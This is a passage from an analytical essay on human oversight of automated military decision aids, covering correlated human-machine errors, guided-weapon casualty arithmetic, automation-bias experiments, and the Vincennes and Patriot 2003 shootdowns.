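In the rectangle experiment, the aid classified each item independently of the student. Outside the laboratory, people and machines often rely on the same evidence and so make the same errors. A person who catches most errors in general may therefore catch few of the machine's.

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. In 20 cases the software misread an image, and in the other 30 a database entry was out of date. A reviewer who checks the images but trusts the database catches 80% of the misreadings, or 16, and none of the outdated entries, so c is 32%, not 80%. A second reviewer who works in the same way would catch about three more errors, and adding more such reviewers could never bring the total above 20. If the first reviewer also obtained a recent picture of each site, and so caught half of the outdated entries, that reviewer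 alone would catch 31 errors, more than any number of reviewers could catch without the pictures.

The reviews before the strike on the school at Minab had this weakness, because they relied on the same outdated entry. Bo cites the term "forced errors" for human errors that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. The term would fit an analyst who saw only the old entry, but not commanders who, according to CNN's sources, saw a warning that the record was outdated and approved the target anyway.

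Shared evidence also makes agreement between a person and a machine less informative, so anyone who treats their judgments as independent can be far too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken by itself, means a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if they read the same test result in the same way, the second flag adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%.

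Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of counting evidence twice when the person and the machine both have it. In their model, advice never makes a person do worse if they combine the evidence correctly, but even informative advice can do so if they make this mistake. This harm is most likely when the machine is weak and the person already knows much of its evidence.

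How far human and machine errors overlap depends on the subject. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of the OpenAI models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and machine errors was 0.96 for a set of questions about future events and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. Byun and Wilder then combined the forecasts by a cautious rule that assumes little about how good the AI is. Compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, this brought no gain on the first set and reduced the average squared error by less than 3% on the second. A less accurate model can be more useful if it makes different errors from people. When the model was prompted to reason as a contrarian,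 its own forecasts became less accurate, but the correlation on the second set became negative and the reduction in error grew to about 6%.

### Better aim at wrong targets

Delegating the steering of a weapon leaves the error rate in choosing targets unchanged, but it can make each error more likely to kill. Suppose a unit fires one shot in each of 100 engagements and has chosen the wrong target in five of them. If the kill probability, P_k, is 0.1 for right and wrong targets alike, the unit kills 9.5 right targets and 0.5 wrong ones on average. If guidance raises P_k to 0.6, it kills 57 right targets and three wrong ones. There are 19 right kills for each wrong one in both cases, so a report that gave only this ratio would miss the sixfold rise in wrong targets killed per engagement.

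This calculation leaves out the shots that miss, which can also kill people. Suppose that 80% of hits kill, with either weapon, and that one miss in 25 kills a bystander. The unguided weapon then misses with 87.5 of its 100 shots and the guided one with 25. The table adds a third case, in which the unit keeps firing the unguided weapon until it has killed as many right targets as it would with the guided one.

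| | Unguided, 100 engagements | Guided, 100 engagements | Unguided, 600 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets killed | 9.5 | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong targets killed | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bystanders killed by misses | 3.5 | 1 | 21 |
| Total wrong kills | 4 | 4 | 24 |

With these figures, guidance leaves the harm from 100 engagements unchanged, because the fall in stray shots exactly offsets the rise in wrong targets killed. Guidance would reduce the harm in a crowded town, where more than one miss in 25 might kill somebody, and increase it in open country, where almost every miss lands in an empty field.

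The case for guidance is much stronger if the unit has a fixed military aim. To kill 57 right targets, it needs 100 guided shots or 600 unguided ones, and the guided shots cause a sixth as many wrong kills. All of this reduction comes from fewer stray shots. The unit kills three wrong targets either way, and only better identification can lower that number.

The result depends on how the unit uses its better weapon. If it stops once it has achieved its aim, there are fewer engagements and fewer deaths. If it fires every weapon it receives, the number of engagements stays the same or grows. Commanders may also start attacking targets they once considered too close to civilians, as they did with laser-guided bombs in Vietnam.

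### Error rates and numbers of errors

Machines can also raise the number of decisions. A staff that selects 50 targets a day with an error rate of 5% makes 2.5 errors a day. If software lets it select 1,000 a day with an error rate of 2%, it makes 20 errors a day, eight times as many, even though each selection is more likely to be correct. To stay at 2.5 errors a day, the staff would have to cut its error rate to 0.25%, because the rate must fall by the same factor as the number of decisions rises.

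Whether this is worse depends on what the staff would have done under the old process. If they had to decide on the same 1,000 targets in any case, the old process would have taken 20 days and produced 50 errors, so the new one is faster and safer. If they would have attacked only the 50 most important targets, the extra errors come from attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

Reviewers who have less time for each decision are likely to catch fewer errors, so the final error rate is likely to depend on the pace as well. Suppose that the software alone has an error rate of 5%. At 50 decisions a day, the reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions, which leaves about 1.5 errors a day. At 1,000 decisions a day, they catch only 10% of its errors and reverse no correct decisions, which leaves 45. Twenty times as many decisions therefore lead to about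 thirty times as many errors. If the reviewers approve everything, c and w are both zero and the final error rate is the same as the machine's.

Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, expect that in any fast, intense war, staff who can't keep up will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said of the Lavender system that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were always waiting. They conclude that human approval at every step will not work in such wars, and that weapons which decide by themselves are probably inevitable. Their evidence shows that human review can become worthless under pressure, but not that the machine alone would make few enough errors. They give no error rates for human review or for the machine alone.

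The pace is also partly a choice. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, leaving less time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Straight Arrow News reported that, according to two of CNN's sources, commanders had approved outdated records for "expediency".

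## How people use machine advice: the experiments

The override formula depends on how many of a machine's errors a person catches and how many of its correct decisions the person wrongly overrides. Psychologists have studied both in laboratories since the 1990s. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so that its errors get through. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The same person may show both tendencies on the same day.

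Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to deal with a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

### Omission and commission in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on these errors. It compared error rates in a flight task simulated on a desktop computer, with and without a program that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same research, each of 80 students flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge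 went into the red. Half of them also had the monitoring program. The experimenters told this group that the program could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The flights contained 100 events. The program gave correct advice on 88, no prompt on six that needed a response, and a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows how many events of each kind the average student handled correctly. The last figure for wrong instructions was calculated by subtraction from the total.

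| Kind of event | Number | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the program missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the program also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

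Over all 100 events, students with the program did better than those without it, because its help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed its harm on the 12 where it failed. The published abstract reports that students without the program outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 failures but not of all 100 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the same gap as a warning about modern cockpit design. Whether such a program makes a real cockpit safer depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are.

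The students with the program scored almost exactly 88, which is what they would have scored by always obeying it. They caught 47% of its errors but mishandled about 6% of the events it got right, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If they had handled the events it got wrong as well as the other group did, and the rest as they actually did, they would have scored about 95.

Students guessed that the program announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They followed it despite underestimating it, so excessive faith in its accuracy does not explain these results. Students who felt that the program had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Their doubts may have prevented errors, but students who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the program's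 mistakes.

Alberdi and colleagues, who studied alarm systems in health care, object that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same error. For example, a person may see something doubtful but dismiss it because a reliable alarm is silent. Detection theory implies that this can be sound reasoning, even when the conclusion is wrong. Telling that person to pay more attention would not help much.

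Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that they, like students in the laboratory, made errors of omission and commission. Some pilots later reported remembering warning signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested classifications for breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 45%.

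### Information or a recommendation

A machine can present information and leave the choice to the person, or it can recommend a choice. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the two in a targeting exercise. Eighteen participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it, under time pressure. One version of the software only listed relevant information, such as distances. Three others recommended pairings, as a full ranked list, a shorter list or a single best choice. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

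Correct advice made people faster. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only supplied information. When it was right 60% of the time, errors in both kinds of support reduced accuracy. Recommendations probably did more harm at 80% because people who received them could skip comparing the units themselves, whereas people working from a list of distances still had to make the comparison and might notice that something didn't fit.

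One experiment with 18 people proves little, but a later review found a similar pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people performed better and had less to do while the machine worked, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action, the boundary between the second and third of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000.

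This finding concerns cases where the machine fails, so it does not show that machines should never recommend actions. Suppose a crew given plain information chooses correctly in 85% of cases when the machine works and 70% when it fails. With recommendations, the figures are 95% and 40%. Recommendations then lead to more correct choices overall as long as the machine fails less than a quarter of the time. A designer might still prefer plain information if the errors that follow a failure are the lethal ones.

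### A friend-or-foe signal on a rifle

Soldiers have received a very simple form of machine advice about whom to shoot. A device on the rifle sends out a laser signal, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet sends a reply. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment is broken.

Suppose that 80% of friendly soldiers have working equipment that answers an identification device, and no enemies do. If a patrol meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, 60 people give no answer, and 83% of those are enemies. If it meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, 28 give no answer, and only 36% of those are enemies. The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who learned in the first to treat anyone who gives no answer as an enemy could kill friends in the second.

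Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied how people used a simulated version of the device. For each version, they calculated how willing to fire a participant should be, given the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties, and measured how far each participant departed from that. This measure is better than counting how often people agree with a machine, because someone who agrees with a reliable machine may be relying on it as much as they should. Bryant (2009) summarises this work for the Canadian defence research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

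Participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the device was. They trusted devices they believed to be accurate and relied on devices they trusted, but their beliefs were often wrong. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

A separate experiment in the same project shows that soldiers' threshold for firing can shift without any device. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When their instructions included a warning of a general threat, they reported more hostile soldiers. They misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals, and didn't become significantly better at recognising real enemies. A machine that warned of danger in the area could plausibly have the same effect.

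### How reliable an aid has to be

People use advice imperfectly, so a poor aid can leave them worse off than no aid. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) drew 35 results from 20 studies of alarms and similar aids and plotted people's performance against the aid's reliability. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check.

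People may keep relying on a warning aid even when they would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which concerns warnings of aircraft on converging paths, places this danger at reliability levels below about 75%.

Both figures are averages over particular tasks, so a designer can't simply apply either as a standard. The true threshold depends on how good the person is alone. In Douer and Meyer's rectangle experiment, the weaker aid slightly helped the weaker students and slightly harmed the stronger ones. A good radiologist may need an aid far above 70%, while a novice with little information might gain from one below it. An overall percentage also doesn't show whether the aid mostly misses dangers or raises false alarms.

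People can also underuse good advice. McCarley (2020) had people make yes-or-no judgments with and without an aid that gave a confidence level with its advice. The aid's sensitivity was 3, which corresponds to sorting about 93% of items correctly. People with the aid performed close to the least efficient model McCarley compared them with, and they used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

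Automation bias can also grow as machines improve. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors can still get through overall. If a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from half to a fifth, the errors that get through fall from 5% of decisions to 1.6%. But the reviewers become a much weaker safeguard, because they now catch errors in only 0.4% of decisions, down from 5%.

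### West Point cadets identify aircraft

Most of these participants were students or civilians, so the results may not apply to soldiers. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

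Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds of ten or seven seconds each, with some of the features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

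Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds for their main analysis. In these rounds, all the features were at least partly visible and participants could check the advice. The researchers counted participants as following wrong AI advice if they changed their answer to agree with it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Coded trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
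| Rejected right advice, as coded | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice have different denominators. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public are shares of all coded trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. They are about twice the first pair because the AI was wrong about half the time. The model also adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, knowledge of AI and success in practice. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The second pair applies to the override formula because it is the share of the machine's errors that people adopted.

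The experiment is much better evidence on following wrong advice than on rejecting right advice. The count of rejections seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer, received matching AI advice and kept the answer. This would inflate the figures, which make aversion about eleven times as common as automation bias among cadets. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 easy rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number of coded trials (516). If the AI was right in half of those trials, and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" would be such rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

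The experiment also gives little evidence that people defer more to machines than to other people. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%), and the difference was small among the public too. The description of the adviser's testing had a larger effect on the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public reacted almost identically to both descriptions.

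Training may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot show this because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, little better than guessing. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. The cadets were also warier of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

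Knowledge of AI may have a more complicated effect. Two of the same researchers reported in 2024 that, in the full public sample of 9,000, people with no AI background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most were better calibrated. In the comparison with the cadets, knowledge of AI had no detectable effect of its own.

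Several limits matter for any military use of these numbers. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they took a survey of about 12 minutes in which errors had no consequences for them. None was yet an officer with a staff, a commander and a list of targets to get through. The survey tested only errors of commission. Participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to mention, as people must when a machine watches for missiles or pedestrians.

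### Simulated decisions to kill

Another experiment used a far more emotional task and found much greater deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told more than 500 people that they were controlling an armed drone. To convey what an error would mean, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a strike. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each labelled as an enemy or a civilian. One image reappeared without its label, and they had to recall whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their minds.

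The robot's advice was random. Since participants' first answers were usually right, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants still reversed their identification in 58% of these cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Whether the robot was physically in the room made no difference, and participants trusted a more humanlike robot on the screen only slightly more.

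These rates are several times those of the cadets and the public, which may be because the tasks differed. Participants in the drone task relied on a fading memory of an image shown for less than a second, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. A person who has nothing to check the advice against can only weigh their own confidence against the machine's. The drone results therefore apply more to reviewers who get only a glimpse of the evidence than to analysts who can call up another picture. The drone participants were also not soldiers, and a real system that was right only half the time would probably not stay in service for long.

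### Whether the pair beats its better member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but clearly above zero.

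Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and an AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also found losses in tasks that required a decision and signs of gains in tasks that required creating something, such as text. Choosing whether to attack or brake is a decision task.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old. As machines overtake people at more tasks, more human-machine pairs will tend to do worse than the machine alone. But most of the experiments measured only accuracy, so they cannot show whether people prevent the most harmful errors.

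Military exercises rarely report results in a form that would settle this. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH, in which its battle managers worked alongside software that proposed responses to a simulated combat problem, such as which aircraft to send against which threat. After the second trial, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software had produced ten options in about ten seconds while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later said that the software and the people had similar error rates. For the third trial, it reported that in the best case 97% of the software's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people, who took about 19 minutes.

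The last comparison sets the best software against the people as a group, so it exaggerates the typical difference. More importantly, these rates are for options. They do not show how often a battle manager picked a bad option from the software's list or rejected a good one, which we would need to know to judge whether the team made better decisions. If software offers ten options in ten seconds and one has a fatal flaw, somebody must still find the flaw, and the time saved in producing the options could be used to look for it or to attack sooner.

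### Remedies and what they did

Warning people about automation bias helps a little. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same cockpit task, either alone or in crews of two. Some were told they could check the program's instructions, some were told they must, and some received an explanation of both kinds of error and how to avoid them. The explanation reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. Telling students to check made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

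A second crew member did not help either, perhaps because each person left the checking to the other. The co-pilots in this experiment also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other duties. A second reviewer with no other work might do better.

Mosier and colleagues made some of the airline pilots accountable for their decisions and found no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may have made them more careful, or they may have felt responsible because they were already careful.

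Telling people how reliable the machine is has worked well in some experiments, including the one with the friend-or-foe device. In another, a paper exercise, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an engine fire. The computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and the text stated how often each source was right. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and still believed the computer. If so, a reliability figure would not have helped them, since they weren't comparing the two sources.

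How information about reliability is presented also matters. Bryant reports that in another experiment with the friend-or-foe device, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as its reliability fell. They relied on the device more appropriately when the reliability and the identification appeared together rather than separately. The West Point cadets also responded sensibly when given only a description of how well the adviser had been tested. However, across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI performed together. One explanation is that a stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate and the person knows what to do when it is low.

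Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its advice. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that worked best made people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. A plausible explanation can instead lead people to stop checking.

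One way to make people think for themselves is to have them decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other measures, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

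Deciding first is not enough to prevent over-reliance, since every participant in the simulated drone strikes decided before the robot gave its advice and most still gave way. Deciding first may also make people cling to their answer when the machine is right, and a crew with seconds to react to a missile may have no time to decide twice. Buçinca and colleagues' participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an organisation that chose its software by user preference would tend to reject those designs.

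## Air defence accidents under automated and manual control

Air-defence crews face the problem studied in those experiments, but with live missiles and very little time. They watch radar detections, called tracks, on a screen and decide which are enemy aircraft or missiles. Official inquiries into several false alarms, in which crews fired at friendly or civilian aircraft, describe in unusual detail what the equipment indicated and how the crews used that information.

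### Why crews handed over firing decisions

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 27 kilometres in 90 seconds. Suppose a ship's radar first detects ten such missiles at that distance, and the crew needs 15 seconds to check each one and approve a shot. The crew can approve shots at only six before the missiles arrive, even ignoring the time interceptors need to reach them. An attacker who fires enough missiles at once can therefore overwhelm any defence that waits for a person to approve each shot.

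Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* reports that this need for speed had led at least 30 countries to field defences that can fire by themselves under human supervision. These defences include Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software classifies and ranks the objects it is tracking, and an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it. Aegis crews can approve each shot or let the system fire at targets that meet preset criteria. Many warships also carry a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, although the crew can order it to hold fire.

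When an air defence system is in automatic mode, the crew still chooses the mode, loads the identification codes, and watches for mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that the danger of such a system depends on how much damage it can do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. A person who must approve every shot can stop after the first bad one, but only if they can tell that something has gone wrong. An unsupervised weapon might keep firing until it runs out of missiles.

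### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony almost minute by minute.

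The Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and there were intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

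Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II codes. The airliner sent the same Mode III code throughout its flight. The table compares the record from the ship's main computer with what the crew did. Distances are in nautical miles.

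| Minutes after detection | Main computer's record | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, 34 miles away | An operator reported a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 4 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand in reply. Another told headquarters it was an F-14 |
| 5 | Climbing past 10,000 feet, 20 miles | The captain held fire, although he had planned to shoot at this distance |
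| 6 | 12,000 feet, 14 miles | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | Nearly 13,000 feet, 10 miles | The captain had turned the firing key, and two missiles left the ship |

The Mode II code appeared briefly on a separate readout. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the readout kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds because its range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. Fogarty thought the readout could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main computer never attached the code to the airliner.

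The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator's console should have shown the altitude rising. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that he had confused the altitude with the range, which was falling. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking it. He testified that he relied on people he knew to be reliable. The large screens could not show altitude, and the captain was watching the gunboats.

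The official inquiry contradicts a claim that writers on automation often make about this case, that people rejected a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar, and an operator had first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Aegis did hold a correct altitude, course and Mode III code, all consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes flew along civilian routes.

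The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that a captain who had relied only on the main computer might not have fired. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. All three were American officers judging an American crew, and Iran did not provide the flight recorder.

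The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft but reached a different conclusion. Two of them recalled thinking it was a regular pilgrim flight, and their captain judged it no threat, having noted that it was at 11,000 feet and that no radar signals were coming from it. This suggests that a crew could have read the available data correctly, but the comparison is not entirely fair, since the aircraft was not flying straight at the Sides and the frigate's crew was not in a gun battle.

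Experience may also have misled the Vincennes' crew about how common airliners were. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews seldom found an airliner suspicious enough to challenge, although a single control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

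### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's computer identified the objects it tracked, and it made two disastrous errors. The first involved a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They queried the track and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile that killed both airmen.

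The crew had little to check the symbol against. Patriot shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. If they held fire and the symbol was right, they might lose their radar and their lives. The British board of inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

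US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder. It concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown. But it listed seven other contributory factors. The programmers had set criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The crew's training had concentrated on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

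On 2 April, ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the misidentification. The summary came out more than 20 months after White's death, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

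The second battery's agreement may have been weak confirmation, because if both computers applied the same criteria to similar radar data, they could make the same mistake. The second shootdown also shows the limits of human supervision. Defense One points out that operators could have disabled Patriot after an error to prevent more deaths, but whatever the army did after the Tornado was shot down did not prevent White's death.

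### Two out of eleven, or two out of 41,000

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the main combat phase. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns made up 18% of engagements, which the army considered unacceptable. Because there were so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 2% to 52%.

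*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a television investigation, gives a higher count, reporting that Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of the 12 times it was used. The extra case was probably not an attack by Patriot but an incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, estimated that up to 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to cause a death. With a tenth as many sorties and the same error rate, the expected number of shootdowns would have been 0.2, and about 2% of engagements would have been against friendly aircraft, even though the equipment and crews were no better.

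Patriot also performed its main task well in 2003, unlike in 1991, when the evidence for its successes was weak. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot units did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A crew that distrusted every missile symbol would have protected the two aircraft but might have let some of the nine missiles through.

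### Crews unready to supervise

John Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, investigated how Patriot crews had come to depend on the software. An army general had requested the study because he worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". In 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train.

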